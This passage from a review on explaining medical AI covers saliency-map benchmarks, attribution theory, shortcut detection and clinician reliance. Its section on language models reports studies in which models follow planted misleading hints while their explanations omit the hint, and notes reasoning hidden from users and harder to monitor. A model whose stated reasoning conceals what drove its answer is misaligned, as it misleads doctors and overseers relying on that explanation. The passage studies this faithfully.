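The third row shows the scores for a single mask, the same for every patient, that marks where the abnormality usually appears. These scores should worry anyone who uses heat maps to find disease, because the mask scored higher than seven of the eight methods for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions, was significantly better than the mask.

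XRAI also failed the randomization test on both datasets, so the method that was best at finding disease was not sensitive enough to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets but did not beat the average mask on either. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in the earlier study, passed here, perhaps because of the pass mark. Arun and colleagues required the scrambled network's map to differ from the original by at least as much as two patients' maps typically differ. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this may be an easy standard for a method that traces outlines. Arun and colleagues also mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, which suggests that clinicians' approval cannot replace such tests.

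Arun and colleagues then trained the same type of network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two networks' maps for pneumothorax had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Networks trained to outline the abnormality reached 0.98. Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, as the Rashomon effect would suggest, so low similarity does not prove that the maps are unfaithful. But after a routine software update, the explanation a radiologist sees for a scan could change even though the diagnosis stayed the same.

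*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. One measure was the area where two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a lesion covers 10 square centimetres and the heat map covers the lesion and another 30 square centimetres, the score is 10/40, or 0.25. The other measure was the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's hottest point lies inside the outline.

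Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue).

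The maps also tended to be better when the network was more confident, although the correlation was weak (0.29). This is a drawback for a radiologist, who would most want help with the doubtful scans.

### A faithful map can miss the lesion

These comparisons measure whether a heat map finds the disease, not whether it faithfully shows what the network used. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. It would miss undiagnosed patients, who don't have a tube yet. A faithful heat map would highlight the tube, and would score poorly if much of the tube lay outside the marked area. An unfaithful map that always highlighted the usual site of a collapsed lung would score higher and hide the network's reliance on the tube. Arun and colleagues mention chest tubes as a limitation of their test.

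According to Saporta and colleagues, a low score may mean that a good map has revealed a network that relies on the wrong part of the image, that a bad map has misrepresented a sound network, or that both are at fault. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell which. They most fear that a hospital will reject a sound network because of a bad map.

Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how hard it is to tell whether a map describes what the network computed. The network recognised these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of images. The network might have relied on something that accompanies the devices, such as the position of a very ill patient. Or it might have relied on the devices themselves, and Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse to show a thin wire.

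The two studies are therefore good evidence against using heat maps to show radiologists where the disease is, a task that networks trained on outlines do better. They are weaker evidence about whether heat maps accurately describe what the model computed.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A more direct test of faithfulness is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. Bodria and colleagues describe several versions, including the reverse, which adds inputs one at a time, from least to most important, and checks that the model's performance keeps rising.

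da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used both deletion and experts' outlines. The study trained three networks to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using a public collection of 220,026 small microscope images. It compared the heat maps with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 images. For the deletion test, software replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps:

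score = (1/100) Σ [*b*(*x*) − *b*(*xₖ*)],

where *b*(*x*) is the network's original probability of cancer and *b*(*xₖ*) is its probability after step *k*. If the network starts at 0.95 and averages 0.34 over the 100 steps, the score is 0.61. In the table, the overlap figures are for the most accurate network and the deletion scores are averages over all three.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Deletion score | Seconds per image |
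|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

SHAP was the most faithful by this measure but only third in overlap, so the map that looks best to a pathologist may not describe the network most faithfully. Grad-CAM, the most used method in medical imaging studies, came last on both measures. Grad-CAM++ did better on both and takes hardly any longer to run.

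The deletion test can mislead because an image with thousands of pixels replaced by a flat colour doesn't look like real tissue. The network's probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the highlighted pixels removed and measure how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels in a benchmark of this kind. But the retrained network may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

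da Silva also found that the more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81, and infers that the networks had learned medically relevant features. There were only three networks, all trained and tested on tissue from the same two hospitals, so this is weak evidence. It would also help to compare the maps with an average mask, as Arun and colleagues did. The collection labels an image as cancer only if there is cancer in its central part, so a map that always highlighted the centre might do quite well.

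Pathologists normally examine whole slides, which software divides into thousands of such images before combining the results. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note that researchers widely use heat maps to check these larger systems but have hardly studied whether the maps are valid. They propose a way to test the maps without outlines from pathologists, and compare six methods.

### When methods disagree

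If two methods explain the same prediction differently, a doctor might conclude that at least one is wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. The data scientists mainly compared the lists of most important inputs, the order of the inputs, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

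Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these comparisons. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. If two methods each list five inputs for the sepsis alarm and three are on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same place on both lists.

The researchers applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models for criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the 11 most important words. Agreement was higher on the criminal records, but these had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 inputs on average, an agreement of 0.71, so a fairly high score there is little evidence that the methods agree. On photographs,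 LIME and SHAP ranked patches of pixels in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had almost no correlation when ranking single pixels.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score is three times the patient's lactate level plus the patient's age in decades, and a patient is one unit of lactate and five decades above the baseline. The gradient shows how fast the score would change with each input. It is 3 for lactate and 1 for age, so it ranks lactate first. Integrated gradients show how much each input has added to the score relative to the baseline. They give 3 to lactate and 5 to age, so they rank age first. This difference probably explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on the criminal records. Plain and smoothed gradients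 agreed strongly with each other, as did integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

Few users seem to choose between methods on these grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

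Explanation methods also disagree on medical data. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five methods to a language model that sorted medical abstracts by topic. SHAP and LIME agreed most, but their agreement averaged only 0.31, where identical explanations would score 1. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident. Methods seem to agree better on images. In da Silva's comparison, the overlap between two methods' maps averaged between 0.52 and 0.71 on a similar scale. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on detecting tuberculosis from X-rays, reports that Grad-CAM and XRAI generally highlighted similar regions but sometimes differed in how much they highlighted and how strongly.

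One response is to show clinicians only the results that several methods agree on. *ColonScopeX* (2025), a system for detecting bowel cancer early, lists the inputs that both LIME and SHAP rank as important. This removes some noise, but both methods can be wrong in the same way, because both usually rely on the model's predictions for artificial patients. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have shown how to exploit this weakness to make a biased model look harmless under both methods.

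A single method can also give inconsistent explanations for the same prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that LIME is unstable for patients with few similar cases in the data and for those near the threshold between two predictions. These are often the patients for whom a doctor would most want an explanation.

### What a SHAP value cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions about a model cannot be answered reliably from its SHAP values or integrated gradients, even if the software computes them perfectly.

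The proof applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

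A small example shows why these properties cause problems. Three models predict sepsis risk from the pulse alone. The patient's pulse is 104, and the baseline is 70.

| | Risk at 70 | Risk at 100 | Risk at 104 | Risk at 108 | SHAP value of pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 26% | 30% | 34% | 20 points |
| Model B | 10% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 20 points |
| Model C | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |

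Completeness forces all three SHAP values to equal 30 − 10 = 20 points. But a slightly faster pulse would raise the risk in model A, lower it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. A doctor who sees only the 20 points can't tell which model the hospital is using. The same problem occurs in models with more inputs because, by linearity, the pulse would still get 20 points if each model also added a term for temperature.

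Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, as for a diagnostic test. Suppose the doctor uses a rule based only on the attributions to decide whether the predicted risk rises with the pulse. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of returning "yes" for any model in which the risk rises, and its specificity is its lowest chance of returning "no" for any model in which the risk falls. Because models A and B have the same SHAP value, a rule that returns "yes" with probability *q* for one must do so for the other. Its sensitivity is then at most *q* and its specificity at most 1 − *q*, so their sum cannot exceed 1, which is the sum for a coin toss.

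The theorem assumes that the input can take a range of values around the patient's, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes curves that bend in the ways shown in the table. Large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model, a positive attribution for an above-average pulse does show that the risk rises with the pulse.

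The result also applies to finding shortcuts. If model C's risk were 10% at pulses of 70 and 104 but 30% at 100, the pulse would have a SHAP value of zero even though the model uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trial eligibility rules that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results, but this inference does not hold in general.

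The theorem covers every curve that a network could represent, and a real sepsis model may be smoother than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were often less reliable for such questions than the plain gradient. Their remedy is to run the model on the changed input, for example by entering a pulse of 108 to see what it would predict. This works even for a secret model, provided that the supplier lets the hospital run it on altered records.

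### How researchers found shortcuts in X-ray models

The main practical use of a faithful explanation is to show whether a model relies on a shortcut. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found a shortcut in networks that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays, so the network could improve its predictions by recognising where an X-ray came from. It had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

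The team then trained a network to recognise which institution an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every one from the National Institutes of Health, without looking at the lungs, would achieve an AUC of 0.86. Heat maps helped show some of the clues to an X-ray's origin, such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. But the team found the problem by testing at another hospital, and the second network suggested its cause.

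The study of COVID-19 networks mentioned earlier, which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee published in 2021, relied more on explanations. Many datasets at the time took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources and much lower on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, and image-generating networks altered the same features when they made an X-ray look more or less like COVID-19. When the researchers then swapped the markers between images, the predictions changed. This last result is the most convincing because it tests the networks' behaviour directly, whether or not the maps are faithful.

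DeGrave, Lee and colleagues later audited five classifiers that predict whether a skin lesion is cancerous. For each photograph, an image-generating network produced one version that the classifier scored as more benign and one that it scored as more malignant. Two dermatologists then described the differences. The classifiers used some of the same features as dermatologists, such as the lesion's pigment pattern, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. An ordinary heat map would be unlikely to reveal the effect of colour balance, because heat maps highlight specific locations and colour balance affects every pixel.

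These audits took months of work by people who suspected a problem, and developers often do much less. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a network for classifying chest X-rays, reports a clinician review of 100 Grad-CAM maps, all from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. The maps averaged 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, and 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but nine highlighted visible artefacts. A plausible map is weak evidence that a network is sound, for the reasons the randomization tests showed. The nine suspicious maps are more useful, because the developers could remove each artefact from the image and check whether the network still classified it correctly.

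### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

The researchers in the COVID-19 study had good reason to suspect the markers, but a hospital checking a new product may not know what to look for. In 2022 Adebayo and different colleagues tested this situation by planting shortcuts in image classifiers, including networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. The shortcuts included a visible tag, a stripe and a slightly blurred background. They then tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, tests for concepts, and lists of the most influential training images.

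The explanations could confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspected. They were ineffective when the user did not know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting a planted signal in networks that did not rely on it. An auditor could therefore miss a real shortcut and spend time investigating one that the network does not use.

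Susu Sun and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2023. They planted three kinds of artificial signals in chest X-rays and tested five post hoc methods and one interpretable network. SHAP and the interpretable network reliably identified the faulty behaviour. But the researchers could measure whether each method pointed to the signals because they had planted them, whereas a hospital would have to notice the problem among thousands of ordinary explanation maps.

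A network that reads scans has no list of the effects it has learned, unlike the additive model in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem. For these networks, a hospital would do better to start with external validation, which can show that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Explanations can then suggest causes, which the hospital can test by altering the images.

### Features inside the network

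Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce the missing list. A layer of a neural network represents an image as a list of numbers *x*, perhaps a thousand long, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder rewrites *x* as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. It first computes how active each feature is, *h* = max(0, *Wx* + *c*), and then tries to rebuild the original numbers as *x*′ = *Vh* + *d*. Training chooses *W*, *V*, *c* and *d* to minimise

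|*x* − *x*′|² + λ Σ *hⱼ*.

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and name it, for example "pacemaker". Unlike concept tests such as TCAV, this does not require anyone to specify the concept beforehand, so it could in principle reveal an unexpected shortcut.

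Researchers have begun to apply the method to medical models. A 2025 study of a network for mammograms found features that often matched masses and suspicious calcifications, and others that reflected confounding factors. Another 2025 study found features for tubes, pacemakers, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers also turned features up or down to see whether the reports changed accordingly, with mixed success. This is a better test than naming the features, because a feature may match a medical concept and still have little influence on the report.

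The randomization test also gives reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on language models whose weights were random. By standard automated measures, the resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. An autoencoder can pick up patterns in the inputs even if the model has learned nothing, much as guided backpropagation traces the outlines in a picture. A feature that responds to pacemakers is therefore only a candidate explanation until someone shows that removing the feature changes the model's predictions.

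The list may also be incomplete. The rebuilt numbers *x*′ never match *x* exactly, and a shortcut could lie in the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A developer can check how much this matters by running the rest of the network on *x*′ in place of *x*. If the diagnoses change for many patients, the features leave out something the network uses.

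## Whether the written reasoning of language models explains their medical answers

A large language model can answer a medical question and give its reasons in plain English, which doctors can read far more easily than a heat map. Even Rudin accepts that black boxes dominate language tasks, so these written reasons are likely to be the only explanation doctors see.

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the question and everything it has generated so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Many models generate reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can therefore influence it, whereas a rationale generated after the answer cannot. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical purpose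 of a chain of thought as giving the model more room for intermediate computation.

Either kind of text can be medically sound without having produced the answer. The network may have learned to link a set of symptoms to a disease so strongly that the answer is practically fixed before the reasoning begins. It can still generate the explanation a textbook would normally give for that answer.

Lack and colleagues note that commercial products often hide the reasoning text from users, or replace it with a smaller model's summary or a status label such as "analysing".

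### Two tests on one medical question

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question or deleting part of the reasoning. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used both tests on questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The correct answer is option A, Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. Option B is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, another inherited immune disorder.

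In the first test, the researchers add a hint to the question, a line saying that the correct answer is B. Suppose the model switches from A to B and explains that repeated infections suggest white blood cells that cannot reach infected tissue. This reasonably describes leukocyte adhesion deficiency. But the hint is the only difference between the two versions of the question, so if the model reliably gives A without it and B with it, the hint caused the change, and an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful.

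For the second test, the model lists its reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. In the boy's case, the three steps concerned his infections, his colouring and his blood cells. The researchers blank out one quotation at a time and run the model again. If the answer changes only when they remove the quotation about his blood cells, one of the three steps affected the answer.

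An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it seems. All three findings point to the same disease, so a doctor who used all three might still reach the diagnosis from any two. Deleting "recurrent bacterial infections" also removes very little information, because the next sentence mentions that the boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

Other researchers edit the reasoning text itself. They might delete a step, change a decisive word or cut the text off halfway, then let the model continue to an answer. This tests more directly whether the answer depends on the text.

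### What the tests have found

The early tests used general questions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. The rate at which the reasoning text disclosed a hint was often below 20%, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*.

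Afolabi and colleagues found similar problems in three commercial models on 100 medical questions.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Steps whose deletion changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |

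Choosing the hinted option is sometimes reasonable, since a user who says which answer is correct may be right. Failing to disclose the hint's influence is more worrying, because a doctor reading the explanation would have no sign of it. But disclosure did not make Claude's answers safer, since it chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. The older trick of always putting the correct answer in the same position had almost no effect on any of the three models.

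The deletion results are harder to interpret. For ChatGPT, deleting a step corrected 31% of wrong answers on average and made 5% of right ones wrong, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the stated reasons were often unfaithful. But ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so on average a deletion turned about 4.6 right answers wrong and about 2.5 wrong answers right. The model was probably also least certain about the questions it got wrong, so almost any change to those questions might have changed its answers.

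Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 medical questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One kind gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. Something similar can happen in a hospital when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

The bare assertion was more persuasive than false evidence. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after false evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's likelihood of choosing the option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4 points.

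The researchers then checked whether the models disclosed the misleading sentence in 1,153 of the questions. In the two models whose reasoning text they could read, that text mentioned the sentence 81–98% of the time. The final responses mentioned it much less often. After a bare assertion, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses left it out, and 61% of the responses that omitted it gave the wrong option. A doctor who could read only the response would miss a warning that the reasoning text might well contain.

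In a further experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 cases in which a small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence in its reasoning. They cut each reasoning text off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. If the model still tended to reach the wrong answer, the misleading sentence must have influenced it through the reasoning text. The wrong answer typically became at least as likely as not about a third of the way through the text when the misleading sentence gave false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The reasoning text had therefore helped to produce the wrong answer, even though a reader could not tell from it where the error came from.

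Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, which tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a small Llama model still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, in 72.9% of cases the reasoning text did not reflect such edits and the answer stayed the same. The unchanged answers were usually defensible, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found almost none in which the edit clearly changed the correct option. But reasoning based on the edited question should still have mentioned the new facts.

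Damaging the reasoning text also made little difference to accuracy, which changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. Nine of the models answered without any written reasoning as well, and the typical one was about as accurate that way.

Xu, Gao and colleagues call such text "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. Decorative text is unfaithful only if it misdescribes what the model used. For example, a model might use the boy's silver hair to reach its diagnosis and mention it in its reasoning, even though editing that sentence would not change the answer.

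The two studies may differ because they tested different situations. A model that has learned the answer to an exam question may not need to reason in writing, whereas in the 40 cases a misleading sentence had pulled the model towards another answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It found that the reasoning behind correct clinical answers often had less causal influence than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. The models with downloadable weights in the study by Xu, Gao and colleagues were also small and got only 24–68% of the questions right, so the 72.9% may not apply to the best models of late 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

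Reasoning text can still help catch errors. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another language model to identify answers that the misleading sentences had corrupted. When given an open model's full reasoning and instructions on what to look for, it caught 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. From final responses alone, it caught at most 32%. A hospital that buys a commercial model without access to its reasoning text loses much of this protection. The hospital could still plant a false diagnosis in some test records and measure how often the model repeats it.

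### How readers respond to written reasons

An explanation can mislead people even if it contains few factual errors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions. Some participants saw only an image classifier's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations, so they could support a prediction but not show how the classifier had made it.

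In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether spots were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the classifier was right about ten of them.

| Change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the classifier was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

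The written explanations made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. When the classifier called one harmless mole a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, a recognised warning sign. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

On average, the written explanations still helped because the classifier was usually right. If their effects stayed the same, they would stop being more helpful than a prediction alone once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy is an incomplete measure here because missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than worrying about a harmless mole.

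In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever the explanation. But without AI they had named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience helps. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the classifier was right.

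The physicians improved most when they saw the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points, compared with 18 when they also saw a written explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

Physicians were also more vulnerable if they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. When the advice came with written explanations, seeing it first raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the classifier was right. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Xuhai Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while the explanation can become part of the evidence for less experienced people.

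Ghassemi, a leading supporter of clinical validation, co-wrote the study. The paper proposes showing the public how uncertain the AI is, and giving clinicians a short rationale, with more evidence when they disagree with the AI. It does not recommend abandoning explanations.

Lack and colleagues go further, arguing that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. They think phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system resemble a person deliberating. This resemblance makes deference possible, and people defer if they also believe the system knows more than they do. The resemblance is not enough by itself, since nobody defers to every person who can think. Lack and colleagues would still use reasoning text to improve accuracy and moderate outputs, which is compatible with using it to catch errors.

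Their paper presents an argument without an experiment, and the dermatology results support it only in part. GPT-4V's written explanations made members of the public defer more, but these were short rationales, not step-by-step reasoning. The explanations did not make physicians defer more when the physicians had committed to a diagnosis first.

### Cited sources

A citation can be useful even if nobody knows how the model reached its answer. If a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, a doctor can check whether the guideline recommends that drug for that kind of patient. This check works whether the model used the guideline to choose the drug or found it afterwards.

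Many of the citations language models give do not support their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, passes the relevant extracts to a language model, and links its answer to them. Physicians judged that only 60.6% of the cited sources supported the answer, though about 80% of answers had at least one supporting source. These figures come from one specialty and from Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that is no longer among the strongest, so newer systems may do better. On a larger set of 4,855 questions, the system found enough evidence within three searches for fewer than half.

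Supporting sources were a useful sign of a correct answer. The system was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources found that at least one supported the answer, and on 66% of the other questions. The 46 physicians in the study answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing the system's answers and sources.

Apparent support from a source also misled physicians when the system was wrong. Physicians who had the right answer and saw no support for the system's wrong one kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with apparent support may already have been more plausible. Still, a genuine source can support a wrong answer, for example if it describes a different stage of the disease, so the doctor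 also has to check that it applies to the patient.

The physicians in this study had to rate every source, but doctors in a busy clinic might not open them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

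## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation such as a heat map, SHAP chart or written rationale can describe a model faithfully without changing a clinician's decision. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers compare clinicians who see only a model's predictions with clinicians who see the same predictions and an explanation.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

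Explanations should promote appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Many developers hope that explanations will make clinicians trust AI more, but more trust improves decisions only when the advice is good. Clinicians under-rely on AI when they reject right advice and over-rely on it when they follow wrong advice. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output in place of one's own judgement.

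An explanation can lead clinicians to make more correct decisions without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 100 patients, such as whether they have pneumonia, and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians follow its advice in 70% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. They get 56 decisions right by following good advice and 12 by rejecting bad advice, a total of 68. If an explanation makes the advice more persuasive and both rates rise by 10 percentage points, the total rises to 64 + 10 = 74.

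If the AI is right about only 40 patients, the same change does harm, lowering the total from 28 + 36 = 64 to 32 + 30 = 62. The last column of the table shows the result if the explanation instead helped clinicians follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

| Correct decisions per 100 | Follow 70% of right and 40% of wrong advice | Follow 80% and 50% | Follow 80% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
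| AI right in 80 cases | 68 | 74 | 78 |
| AI right in 40 cases | 64 | 62 | 74 |

In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and clinicians follow right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, the share of correct decisions is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

Raising *r* and *w* by the same amount *d* changes this share by *d* × (2*a* − 1), which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Experiments with an accurate AI will therefore tend to show a benefit from any explanation that makes clinicians follow the AI more often. That benefit could disappear at a new hospital where the AI is less accurate.

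The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are in medicine. It also counts clinicians as following the advice even if they would have made the same decision without it. Recording each decision before and after the advice helps show whether the advice changed it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Eighteen of these measured what clinicians did with the advice, most often as simple agreement with the AI. Only 13 of the 45 reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

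### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure (when the lungs suddenly can't meet the body's needs). Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

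Each participant judged nine cases for each of three diseases. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI and measured baseline accuracy, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see each prediction with a heat map over the X-ray and 231 to see the prediction alone. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition.

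| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

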